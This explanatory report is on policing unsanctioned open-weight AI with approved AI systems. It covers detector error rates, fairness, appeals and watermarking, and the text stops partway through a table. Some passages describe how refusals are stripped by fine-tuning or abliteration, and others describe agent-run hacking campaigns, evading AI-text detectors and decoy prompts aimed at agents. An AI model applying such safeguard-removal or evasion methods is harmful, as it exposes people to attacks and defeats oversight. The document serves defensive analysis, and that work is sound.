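# Using sanctioned AI systems to monitor and constrain unsanctioned ones

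## What it means to police unsanctioned AI with sanctioned AI

Policing unsanctioned AI with sanctioned AI means using approved AI systems to find, identify and restrain AI systems that run without approval. Approval comes from whoever has authority over the setting, such as a bank or a government, and does not imply that the system behaves well. An unsanctioned system is typically a copy of a published model that somebody has altered and runs on a private computer, where the model's developer cannot see it. The worry behind the idea is that a law or a company policy can stop a developer from offering a dangerous service but does little about a file that thousands of people have already downloaded.

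### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

A large language model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Given some text, a program uses the weights to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. After "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.92 and "a" 0.03, and spread the rest over tens of thousands of other tokens. A separate step picks one token, usually at random according to these probabilities, and adds it to the text. The process then repeats. Many methods of marking or recognising machine text use these probabilities, and whoever holds the weights controls both the probabilities and how each token is picked.

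The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets customers use the model only through its own interface. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) explains that the developer can therefore see who is using the model and for what, and can update or withdraw it. An open-weight model is a file that anyone with enough computing power can run, change and pass on. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests models, the developer of an open-weight model can no longer monitor use across all copies, ban a user, repair a safeguard after someone finds a hole in it, or withdraw the model. These losses are permanent. The only remaining safeguards are those the developer trained into the model, chiefly a tendency to refuse harmful requests, which a user with the weights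 can train out.

The usual way to remove a model's refusals is fine-tuning, which means continuing its training on a small set of chosen examples. For instance, a model might begin its answer to a request for malware with "I" (as in "I can't help") 95 times in 100 and with "Sure" once. Someone then trains it on a few dozen such requests, each paired with an answer that begins "Sure". Each example shifts the weights slightly until "Sure" becomes the likely opening, and the change tends to carry over to requests that were not in the set. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites an experiment in which 100 hand-picked examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card made Meta's Llama 2 comply with nearly every unsafe prompt it had rejected. Hadley reports that fine-tuning a much larger model, with 70 billion parameters, cost under $200 and reduced its refusal rate to roughly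 one percent.

A newer method, abliteration, needs no training examples for the model to imitate. Researchers found that refusals in many models depend on a particular direction in the model's internal number space, and that editing the weights to delete this direction removes the refusals. A free tool named Heretic automates the job. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (Michigan Public/NPR, 2026) reports that the user types two lines of instructions and may wait only a few minutes. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested the effects using 21,600 decisions under uncertainty and found that deleting the refusal direction also changed how models decide on matters unrelated to refusal. A test that recognises a model by its habits has to allow for these changes.

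### Altered models, private machines and criminal agents

Altered models are easy to find. Michigan Public reported that Hugging Face, the main public library of models, listed over 6,000 abliterated ones in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Sokhansanj searched the same library for words such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered" and collected 8,608 repositories. That count reflects how models are labelled more than how dangerous they are, since the search terms also included "roleplay". The behavioural test is better evidence of danger. Unmodified models complied with 18.8 percent of unsafe requests, while the modified versions in the sample complied with 74.1 percent on average. Hadley's team at Tech Against Terrorism, a counter-terrorism organisation, put terrorism-related requests to two models with their safeguards removed, which complied with 89 and 100 percent of them.

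None of this shows how people use such models, and the evidence on that is mostly anecdotal. Some of it is grim, such as a claim in a pro-ISIS chat room that a member had used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives. But security researchers also want models that will discuss attacks, and police may use them to simulate plots. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, argues that without such models a handful of companies decide what is acceptable for everyone. Lack of approval is poor evidence of harm, which is one reason to distinguish "unsanctioned" from "malicious".

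Running such a model at home depends on quantization, which means storing each weight less precisely. A weight of 0.7312 might take 16 bits of memory. Four bits allow only sixteen values, so if those are 0.1 apart, the program stores 0.7 instead. This shrinks a model with 14 billion parameters from about 28 gigabytes to about 7, small enough for a good gaming graphics card, and the loss of quality is usually modest.

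*Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, gives some idea of the scale. Over 293 days, it found 175,108 machines in 130 countries that were running Ollama, a program for using open-weight models locally, and were reachable from the public internet. Four-bit formats made up 72 percent of the quantizations. Some 48 percent of the machines advertised the ability to call outside tools, which would let the model run code or operate other software, and at least 201 carried standard instructions for an "uncensored" model. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. The scan therefore found people who had changed that setting, carelessly or on purpose, and missed anyone who kept the default, which an owner with something to hide has good reason to do.

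Besides asking AI models questions, criminals now use agents, which are models that take actions through software tools in pursuit of a goal. In October 2026, Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) described a Chinese-speaking hacker who had used agents to break into the websites of more than 100 companies. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) adds that the agents tried over 1,200 sites and that the AI use cost about $5,000, or roughly $50 per successful break-in. The security company Sysdig has also captured what it assesses to be the first extortion operation that a language model ran from start to finish.

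The hacker in the Reuters case used both DeepSeek, a Chinese family of open-weight models, and Anthropic's Claude Code, a closed product, so the attacks can't be blamed entirely on open weights. Anthropic could, at least in principle, monitor and cut off the accounts involved, but the campaign still succeeded about a hundred times.

### How far open models trail closed ones

If defenders are to rely on having better AI, the size of their lead matters. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far leading open models trail closed ones by finding the day a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI had earlier put the average lag since January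 2026 at four months.

The gap between open and closed models looks somewhat larger in hacking skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on Epoch AI's cyber index in October 2026 and found that the top open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of four to seven months for its predecessor, GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two groups use different tests, so the later figure isn't evidence that the gap has widened again. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also rated GLM-5.2 about level with a closed model from February 2026.

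These numbers may understate how far the open models lag. Public test questions can end up in training data. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests, compared with four to six on public ones. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release.

Open-weight models can still be dangerous while they lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment in which researchers had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. For six releases, the model turned the fixes into working one-click attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with the best closed systems to prepare before similar skills circulate without safeguards. On current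 figures, the lag is about half a year for cyberattacks, and it starts again with every new model.

### The case for defensive AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2023) set out an early and detailed version of the argument in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*. He defines a "rogue AI" as a powerful and dangerous system that tries to carry out harmful goals, whether or not any human intended them. He supports regulation but does not expect it to hold everywhere. Some countries will have weak rules or none. Companies and armed forces under competitive pressure may neglect safety, terrorists will ignore the rules, and other people will break them through negligence. The rules may also come too late or be wrong, since nobody yet knows the best way to evaluate the risks. Because the stakes could include human extinction, he thinks even a small remaining probability of rogue AI is unacceptable, so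 humanity needs a "Plan B".

Bengio reasons that against an enemy smarter than people, it makes sense to use a backup that is also smarter than people, which means an AI. Existing defences assume human attackers. He imagines armies of AI "trolls", each studying the person it is trying to persuade, or millions of computer viruses coordinated in a way no human team could devise. He also acknowledges the danger of using an AI for defence. Nobody knows how to build one that is guaranteed to be safe, so it might itself go rogue, or an operator might seize it for private ends.

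Much of his plan is meant to contain that danger through institutions. The research would be secret, because an attacker, or a rogue AI with internet access, could more easily design around published defences. The laboratories would also keep secret any discovery that makes AI more capable. Bengio expects rogue systems to draw on the latest published research, so unpublished advances should keep the defenders ahead.

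Bengio wants several democracies to host the laboratories. Viruses cross borders, so defences may need several governments to cooperate. If one member country lost its democracy, or one laboratory accidentally created a rogue AI, the others would have comparably strong systems to counter it. The laboratories would also try different approaches and share results with each other. *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, Bengio's short summary of the plan, lists avoiding a single point of failure first among the things the proposal depends on.

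The laboratories would be independent of governments but funded mostly by them. They would be nonprofit because investors would push for market share, discourage sharing, and favour AI that acts on its own, which sells better than safer systems that cannot. Governments are also tempted by military advantage abroad and control of opponents at home, so Bengio proposes that the democracies negotiate the funding jointly and forbid the laboratories to seek military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would set safety standards and might pool computing power. It would be linked to a global body such as the United Nations so that rich countries do not hold all the power. Harmless by-products, in medicine for instance, would go to outside laboratories for general benefit.

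Bengio's proposal is weakest on how to reconcile secrecy with accountability. Citizens cannot easily check a laboratory that keeps its methods and best results from them, and Bengio calls suitable governance essential without saying how an outsider would verify it. He also wanted to avoid companies holding the lead with closed models, but they own the closed models at the front of Raschka's comparison.

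Nouri's *To defend against malicious AI* (2025), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, proposes something more practical, a "digital immune system" of specialised models that learn what normal activity looks like and act on departures from it. It would supplement American policy, which Nouri describes as relying on denying advanced chips to rivals and trusting companies to build guardrails. He finds both inadequate. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking hundreds of them together, and company guardrails can fail under testing and do nothing about open models that anyone can adapt.

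Banks already stop suspicious payments this way, and email providers catch phishing. Nouri would extend the method to power grids, where a model trained on ordinary readings could flag an odd voltage before equipment breaks. He would also extend it to laboratories that make DNA to order, where a system would compare each requested sequence with known pathogen fragments and halt production on a match. He also wants models that detect synthetic images and coordinated bot accounts. He asks the US government to fund purpose-built defensive models and harden them against tampering, set standards and test products against those standards, help small utilities and schools install the products, and involve the engineers who run the systems at risk.

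This is easier to start on than Bengio's network, and it mostly avoids the question of which AI is sanctioned. A grid monitor detects abnormal voltages in the same way whether the cause is an altered open model, a human intruder or a broken transformer. That is useful for protecting a substation, but the alarm doesn't show what sort of system caused it or who is running that system. A defender's AI can also be an open model. Forlini recounts that when an autonomous agent attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company turned to an open model for help after a closed one refused.

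### Four jobs, and which of them need an AI

"Defensive AI" covers at least four jobs, and for some of them the best tool is hardly an AI at all.

One task is recognising text that a model wrote. If the developer has planted a watermark, a deliberate statistical pattern in the choice of tokens, it can be detected by counting. If the pattern favours half the vocabulary at each step, unmarked text should have about 50 of every 100 tokens in the favoured half, and 70 or more would occur by chance in fewer than one in ten thousand 100-token passages. A spreadsheet could run this test, but text without a watermark calls for an AI-text classifier, which is usually a trained model and so an AI itself.

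Investigators can also use an ordinary statistical test to identify the model behind an online service. They send the same prompts to the service and to a known copy of the suspected model, then test whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. Some methods train a classifier on the answers instead.

Detecting an agent on a network can involve several kinds of tools, and some of them don't use AI. Checking a signed credential takes only ordinary cryptography. A decoy server doesn't need AI either, since it can hold a hidden instruction that a language model would probably follow and a conventional program would ignore. A trained model is better suited to judging from a long log of actions whether a person or a model took them.

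A person may be able to respond simply by blocking an address or asking a hosting company to shut down a machine. Using AI to respond becomes attractive when attacks move faster than people can. RAND, an American policy research institute, has considered the most extreme version, a "hunter-killer" AI that would target the rogue system itself.

The months-long lead over open models therefore matters much more for some of these jobs than for others. A more capable model may write a better response to a new attack, but it doesn't improve a watermark test, which depends on the watermark still being there.

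Every detector misses some real targets and flags some innocent cases. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real targets it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of innocent cases it flags. Suppose a school tests a detector on 100 machine-written essays and 200 student-written ones, and it flags 90 of the machine essays and 4 of the students'. Its TPR is 90 percent and its FPR is 2 percent. Most detectors give each case a score, and the operator chooses how high the score must be to count as a flag. With a stricter cut-off, the same detector might flag 70 machine essays and one student's, so three fewer students would be falsely accused but 20 more machine essays would go undetected.

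## Deciding how many false alarms are acceptable

Whether that school should accept four wrongly flagged essays depends on how common machine-written essays are among its students and on what happens to a student it accuses. The detector's maker knows neither. A school that buys a detector first and chooses a cut-off afterwards may find that no setting is good enough for how it plans to use the flags. Working out the tolerable error rate beforehand takes only a little arithmetic.

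### How often a flag is right

Somebody facing a flag cares about precision, the share of flagged cases that are real targets. It depends on the detector's TPR and FPR and also on the base rate, the share of all cases that are real targets before any test. Call the base rate b. Real targets that the detector flags make up b × TPR of all cases, and innocent cases that it flags make up (1 − b) × FPR. So:

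precision = (b × TPR) / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

Suppose a platform scans 1,000,000 texts, 1 percent of which came from a particular unsanctioned model, using a detector with a TPR of 85 percent. It flags 8,500 of the 10,000 real targets. At an FPR of 1 percent, it also flags 9,900 of the other 990,000 texts, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is only 46 percent. Cutting the FPR to 0.1 percent leaves 990 false flags and raises precision to about 90 percent. Raising the TPR to 100 percent while leaving the FPR at 1 percent would raise precision only to 50 percent. When targets are rare, almost all of the improvement in precision has to come from lowering the FPR.

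The same detector can be excellent in one setting and useless in another, because its precision depends on how common machine-written text is. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes a detector with a TPR of 95 percent and an FPR of 5 percent. Its precision is about 16 percent if 1 percent of essays are machine-written, and 95 percent if half of them are. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran the commercial classifier GPTZero on nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. Before ChatGPT came out, it flagged 0.8 percent of applicants, presumably all wrongly. In 2025 it flagged 56 percent, and if its FPR had not changed, at most about one in 70 of those flags was wrong.

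The base rate for an unsanctioned model is usually a guess, because its owner has no reason to report how much text the model produces. If the true rate is one text in 10,000, precision at an FPR of 0.1 percent falls from 90 percent to 8 percent. AI agents may be even rarer among the attackers on a network.

When the target is one particular model, the innocent texts also include everything that people wrote with approved AI. Suppose 20 percent of the million texts came from sanctioned models, and the platform uses a general AI-text classifier that catches 85 percent of all machine writing. It would flag 170,000 of these legitimate texts along with 8,500 from the target model, for a precision below 5 percent. The classifier would be working properly, but it is built to detect machine writing in general, not the writing of one model.

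The false alarm rate also depends on whether the operator counts texts or people. If the false positive rate is 0.1 percent per post and errors are independent, an account with 1,000 innocent posts has a 63 percent chance of being falsely flagged at least once. A platform that suspends accounts after a single flag would therefore mostly suspend people for posting a lot.

### When a flag justifies acting

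How high precision needs to be depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let C_FP be the cost of acting against an innocent party and C_FN the cost of leaving a real target alone. If the probability of a real target is p, acting costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, and doing nothing costs p × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper choice when:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a false accusation costs 20 times as much as a miss, the bar is 20/21, or about 95 percent. Combining this rule with the formula for precision gives the highest FPR that an operator can tolerate:

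FPR ≤ TPR × b/(1 − b) × C_FN/C_FP

The table applies both formulas to the earlier example, with a base rate of 1 percent and a TPR of 85 percent. The cost ratios are illustrative.

| Action | Cost of a false alarm, relative to a miss | Probability needed | Highest tolerable FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label a post as possibly machine-written | 1 | 50% | 0.86% |
| Suspend an account | 20 | 95% | 0.043% |
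| Cut off a server that many customers share | 200 | 99.5% | 0.0043% |
| Isolate a server for ten minutes during an apparent attack | 0.25 | 20% | 3.4% |

The detector with an FPR of 0.1 percent is good enough to label posts but not to suspend accounts. The last two rows concern the same machine, but the required confidence differs because an attack in progress may do much more harm than a short interruption. A drastic response doesn't always need near-certainty, provided the operator can quickly undo it.

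Even these limits are somewhat generous, because precision is an average over all flags. A text that barely passes the cut-off is less likely to be a real target than one with an extreme score, so a careful operator would apply the rule to the borderline cases.

A low FPR is also hard to demonstrate. If a detector makes no mistakes on n innocent texts, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence only that its FPR is below about 3/n. To support an FPR of 0.043 percent, the detector would have to classify roughly 7,000 innocent texts without an error, and those texts would have to resemble the ones it will meet in use. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) summarises an audit by Jabarian and Imas, which found that only one commercial system could still detect machine text when the auditors capped the FPR at 0.5 percent, a looser limit.

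The cost rule's weak point is that somebody has to choose the costs. A platform that suspends an innocent user loses one customer, while the user may lose a livelihood. A company can likewise lose little when its model's safeguards mistake a defender's security work for an attack. Operators who choose the costs themselves will tend to count only their own losses and set the threshold for acting too low.

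### Whose writing gets flagged

A detector can have a low average FPR and still wrongly flag some people's writing again and again. The best-known evidence for this, now mainly of historical interest, is *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023). Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 practice essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent of the TOEFL essays and 5 percent of the American ones.

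The likely cause was perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts each next word. Language models tend to write predictable text, and so do people with a limited English vocabulary. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays' word choices more like a native speaker's, the average share flagged fell from 61 percent to 12 percent. When they had ChatGPT simplify the American essays, the share flagged rose from 5 percent to 57 percent, though it is debatable whether those flags were false, since ChatGPT had rewritten the essays.

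The study was small, as the paper acknowledges, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019. Turnitin, which sells a detector that the study did not test, objected that the TOEFL essays were all under 150 words. In its own test, with up to 2,000 texts per group, Turnitin found no significant difference between native and non-native writers on texts of at least 300 words. On shorter texts, the gap was wider and the FPR was significantly above the company's 1 percent target. A vendor's test of its own product deserves some suspicion, but the finding on short texts was not in Turnitin's interest. That finding matters here because a platform looking for machine-written posts will mostly be scanning short ones.

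Later studies have reached different results. In essays of 250 to 500 words, Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who took English tests. But *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a 2026 comparison by Stowe and colleagues in which sixteen systems flagged English learners' essays more often.

The choice of detector probably explains much of the disagreement. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers, taken from a collection of 135,389 documents that professional editors had corrected. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the FPR ranged from 0.0 percent to 100 percent. Editing by a native speaker raised one detector's FPR from 25 percent to 32 percent and lowered another's from 17 percent to 8 percent. The study had no comparison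 group of native writers, so these figures show that the detectors are unreliable on such writing but don't measure bias against non-native writers. The detectors were also run at their default settings, some of which flagged practically everything. Detectors also differed widely in *BAID* (2025), a benchmark that breaks results down by group. On white students' texts, recall (the share of a class that a detector labels correctly) was 86 percent for one detector and 21 percent for another, a much wider gap than either detector showed between racial groups.

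*Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) found that detectors wrongly flag prose more often the more typical it is. Formal essays by native speakers and academic writing were flagged most, and dialect and non-native text least, so the bias may not be against non-native English as such. Four strong detectors, adjusted to a 5 percent false positive rate on informal human writing, wrongly flagged 71 to 98 percent of formal essays. An operator who tunes a detector on chat messages and then uses it on job applications would get far more false alarms than expected.

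There is less evidence on other groups. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, compared about 60,000 Reddit posts and found that an old GPT-2 detector flagged 1.9 percent of posts from autism forums and 1.5 percent of the others. The gap persisted when they cut every text to 300 words, but they had to infer who was autistic from where people posted. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 10 percent of American teenagers reported being falsely accused of using AI, with Black teenagers reporting it twice as often as white and Latino ones. These figures may reflect teachers' suspicions as much as detection software.

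There is also a mathematical reason to expect some unfairness. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) starts from the fact that an assessor usually doesn't know how a given student writes. For any one student, a detector's TPR minus its FPR cannot exceed the total variation distance between the AI's writing and the student's, which runs from 0 when the two are indistinguishable to 1 when they never overlap. If the distance for one student is 0.7, a detector that catches 85 percent of AI texts must wrongly flag at least 15 percent of what that student writes. Better engineering cannot remove this limit for a single test that looks only at text. The limit matters less when the overlap is small, as rates below 1 percent on Isley's long essays suggest it was there. A watermark gets around the problem by changing the AI's writing so that it is easier to tell apart from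 the student's.

Deliberate evasion lets more of the guilty escape and makes a larger share of flags false. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) describes people who are punished for legitimately using AI to polish their English, while cheats escape by running their text through "humanizer" software. Liang's team cut detection of ChatGPT's admissions essays from as much as 100 percent to at most 13 percent by asking ChatGPT to use more literary language. If the TPR in the million-text example fell to 13 percent, with the FPR still at 0.1 percent, precision would drop from 90 percent to 57 percent, because the detector would flag as many innocent people as before but miss most of the guilty.

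### What happened to people who challenged a flag

Most documented cases come from universities, where an accused person can appeal to an institution. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), a New York court considered an autistic first-year student whose history essay Turnitin had scored as 100 percent AI-generated. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, and both put the chance that it was AI-generated at zero. Adelphi ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop and rejected his appeal. In January 2026 the court annulled the finding against him and ordered the university to expunge it. The university had ignored the two contrary results and denied him an adviser, and the officer who issued the decision also handled the appeal. The court did not determine who wrote the essay. According to Newsday, the professor said he had never treated the score as conclusive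 and had other reasons for suspicion, including that the essay seemed too advanced for a first-year student.

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, described a clearer exoneration in *AI and academic misconduct*. A university gave an autistic student zero for an essay, partly after comparing it with earlier work that it hadn't shown the student. The OIA upheld the complaint, and on reconsideration the university found no misconduct. Its software had already flagged another of the student's essays, which the university accepted was written unaided. In *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*, Wallace (2026) reported that a Houston student who had received an F also appealed successfully.

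Clearing somebody's name does not always undo the damage. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) describes a nursing student at Australian Catholic University whose transcript read "results withheld" for the six months it took to clear her. She believes this helped make her miss out on a graduate job. According to internal documents, there were nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90 percent of them related to AI. The university called those figures substantially overstated but said it had dismissed around a quarter of all referrals. It dropped Turnitin's detector in March 2025.

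These cases can't establish an error rate, because most people who receive a mild penalty never appeal and some who win on procedural grounds may have cheated. But they show that a false flag does more harm when an institution takes months to check it.

### Reducing the harm

The obvious safeguard is to require a second detector to flag the text too. Suppose each detector has a TPR of 85 percent and an FPR of 1 percent, and their errors are independent, so an innocent text that the first detector flags is no more likely than any other innocent text to be flagged by the second. In the million-text example, requiring both flags leaves 7,225 correct flags and only 99 false ones, which raises precision from 46 percent to almost 99 percent. If both detectors wrongly flag the same texts, however, all 9,900 false flags remain.

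AI-text classifiers often make the same mistakes. All seven detectors in Liang's study flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, about 20 percent of the set. With an average FPR of 61 percent, independent errors would have produced at most about three such essays. Park and colleagues found that the four detectors that relied on simple word-probability statistics each wrongly flagged at least 99.8 percent of the manuscripts, so agreement among those four would be worthless as evidence. A second essay by the same person isn't an independent test either, as the OIA's case shows, because whatever feature of the writing fooled the detector once may fool it again. Drafts, a file's editing history or a server's logs are better corroboration because they are a different kind of evidence.

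Human reviewers can provide that, though their skill varies enormously. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites one study in which five people who used language models daily made a single error on 300 articles, and another in which participants in a Japanese survey recognised human text only 31.5 percent of the time. The admissions officers in Isley's study were somewhere in between. Given one machine-written and one human essay, they would have rated the machine-written one as more suspicious about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Of the essays they suspected, GPTZero classified about a third as not AI-written. The officers also tended to give suspected essays lower marks, and an applicant can't appeal against a suspicion that nobody recorded. Reviewers should form a view before they see the detector's score, because an "AI" label can itself change how people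 judge a text.

The OIA's *Casework note* sets out what a fair procedure needs. The institution must prove the misconduct, tell the student in writing what it suspects and why, and share all of its evidence, including the software's report. It should consider whether disability or a first language other than English has affected its suspicions, and explain why a lighter penalty would not be enough. An oral examination can help but is not enough on its own. In a case published in July 2025, the OIA also upheld a complaint from an international student who did badly when questioned long after submitting the work. The university had never asked how the student produced it.

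Such procedures don't prevent an institution from acting. Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, describes a doctoral student whom the University of Minnesota expelled after a full hearing with witnesses and cross-examination. The panel relied on the graders' judgement and on evidence of irrelevant sources and inconsistent testimony, not on AI-detection evidence. A state appeals court upheld the expulsion in February 2026.

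A hearing like that takes months, which is too slow for a server that appears to be attacking somebody. The practical alternative is to start with a step that does little harm to an innocent party, such as limiting an account's posting rate or isolating a machine for a few minutes, and to gather better evidence before doing anything harder to reverse. The step needs to expire automatically unless somebody confirms it. Australian Catholic University's "results withheld" status was reversible in principle, but it lasted through the months when the student was applying for jobs.

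## Putting a watermark into an open-weight model and testing for it

The false positive rate of an AI-text classifier has to be measured, and the result may not hold for other kinds of writing. The designer of a watermark can often calculate the rate in advance, because they chose the pattern and can work out how often it would appear by chance. With an open-weight model, it is hard to keep the pattern in the text, because the user can replace the software that usually produces it.

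### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed the scheme on which much of the later work builds. A language model first computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The marking program steps in between:

1. It feeds the previous token into a hash function, which turns each input into a random-looking number but always gives the same number for the same input.
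2. It uses that number to start a random number generator, which picks a fraction γ of the vocabulary as the "green list" for this position.
3. It adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
4. It converts the logits into probabilities and draws the next token as usual.

With δ = 2, a green token's weight grows about 7.4 times before the program rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A word with a probability of 0.30 rises to 0.76 if all the alternatives are red, meaning not green. But if "Obama" has a probability of 0.99 after "Barack", its probability stays at 0.93 or higher even when it is red. The watermark therefore mostly affects places where the model has a real choice of words. A simpler version in the same paper banned red tokens, which would often have made it impossible to write "Barack Obama".

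Anyone who knows the hash function and the generator can reconstruct the green list at each position and count the green tokens, without access to the model. If a text has T tokens and g of them are green, the test score is:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green count in unmarked text. With γ = 0.25, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If a text of that length contains 90, z is about 6.5. If editing then removes half of the surplus, leaving 70 green tokens, z falls to about 3.3.

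Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their cut-off at z = 4, a score that unmarked text exceeds about three times in 100,000. This is far stricter than the 0.043 percent required for suspending an account in the earlier example. For the 200-token text, the cut-off is 75 green tokens, so the test flags the original but misses the edited version.

The z score treats the count as if it followed a bell curve, which *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes as an approximation for large samples. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) points out that the count in unmarked text follows a binomial distribution. For 90 green tokens out of 200, the bell curve gives a probability of about 3 in 100 billion, while the binomial gives about 7 in 10 billion. Both are negligible here, but the second is about twenty times larger, so a test meant to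 produce extremely few false alarms should use the binomial.

The z-score depends heavily on the length of the text. If 45 percent of tokens are green, as in the example, z is 4.6 for 100 tokens but only 3.3 for 50. Most of the experiments below use 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, which is also the limit in the EU's code of practice on marking AI content. Many social media posts are shorter.

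Watermarks are also harder to detect in predictable text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 texts of 200 tokens with a small model, OPT-1.3B, and detected 98.4 percent of them at the cut-off of 4. The misses were mainly texts in which the model had little choice of words, typically because it was repeating a passage it had memorised. Watermarks in computer code are hard to detect for the same reason. Repetition can cause false alarms. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a person who writes the name 30 times collects 30 green tokens, so the detector should count each distinct pair of tokens only once.

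*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a general version in which the green list can also depend on several preceding tokens. Using fewer tokens makes the watermark harder to remove by editing, because changing one word affects fewer green lists. If the list depends on no preceding tokens, it never changes and the watermark is very robust, but the model then favours the same words everywhere, so an outsider can work out the pattern more easily.

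### Moving the mark into the weights

All four steps happen outside the model's weights. A company that runs a closed model can make sure they happen every time, but someone who downloads the weights chooses the program that draws the tokens. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues point out in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) that this person can draw from the original probabilities. Doing so takes no skill, because ordinary software for running models leaves out the marking step. So the developer has to change the weights before release to make the model's own probabilities favour the pattern.

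A developer can put a watermark into an open-weight model by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The developer runs a "teacher" with the green-list program switched on and trains a "student" to reproduce either its texts or its altered probabilities. The ordinary green-list test then works on the student's output, but the student learns the pattern imperfectly. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the test worked using the AUC, the probability that a random marked text scores higher than a random unmarked one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC fell from 0.99 for a teacher to 0.84 for its student. With a longer context window, the student's AUC was only 0.54, even though the teacher's mark was stronger.

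Their own method, OpenMark, adapts the pattern to the student. A small network assigns a preference to each possible next token based on the ten preceding words. The developer trains this network together with the student to produce a pattern the student can learn, then keeps the network as the detector. Training also makes the student less sensitive to the changes in its weights that would most quickly erase the watermark.

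GaussMark doesn't use imitation. Instead, the developer adds a little random noise to some of the weights and keeps a record of the noise as the secret key. To test a text, the developer calculates the direction in which those weights would have to change to make the text more probable, and checks whether it lines up with the noise. For a text unrelated to the key, the score follows a standard bell curve exactly, whoever wrote the text, so the developer can fix the false positive rate in advance, as with a green list.

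In GaussMark, stronger noise makes the mark easier to detect but the writing worse. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) starts with weak noise, then trains the model with the test score as a reward and a second term that keeps its output close to human writing or to that of a better model. On 200-token news texts at a 1 percent FPR, this raised the TPR from 71 to 98 percent for Llama-2-7B and from 79 to 96 percent for Qwen3-4B, with about the same text quality.

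### OpenStamp step by step

Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, change only the last layer of the model. By that stage, the model has condensed the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state, h. It multiplies h by a large table of weights, U, which has one row for each token, and the product Uh holds all the logits. OpenStamp replaces U with U + ΔW, where:

ΔW = GSP

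The logits become Uh + GSPh, where the added term GSPh serves the same function as the green list. This term is easiest to read from right to left because P acts on the hidden state h first.

- P rearranges the hidden states so that contexts with similar meanings lie close together. The researchers train it to match the similarities that a separate model finds between sentences.
- S decides how much weight to give each of L fixed green lists. The researchers sort the rearranged states into L clusters and fit S so that a state from the third cluster puts most of its weight on the third list.
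- G contains the lists themselves, one per column, with δ beside each green token and 0 beside the others. A secret seed determines which tokens are green.

When multiplied out, ΔW is a table of the same shape as U. The developer adds ΔW to U and publishes the sum, so the released model looks like any other and has no watermarking step that a user could skip.

Suppose the text so far is "The weather today is", there are two lists, δ is 1, and S gives the lists weights of 0.9 and 0.1. With four made-up candidates for the next word, the calculation runs as follows:

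| Next word | Green in | Original probability | Added to logit | Marked probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | list 2 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.24 | −0.50 |
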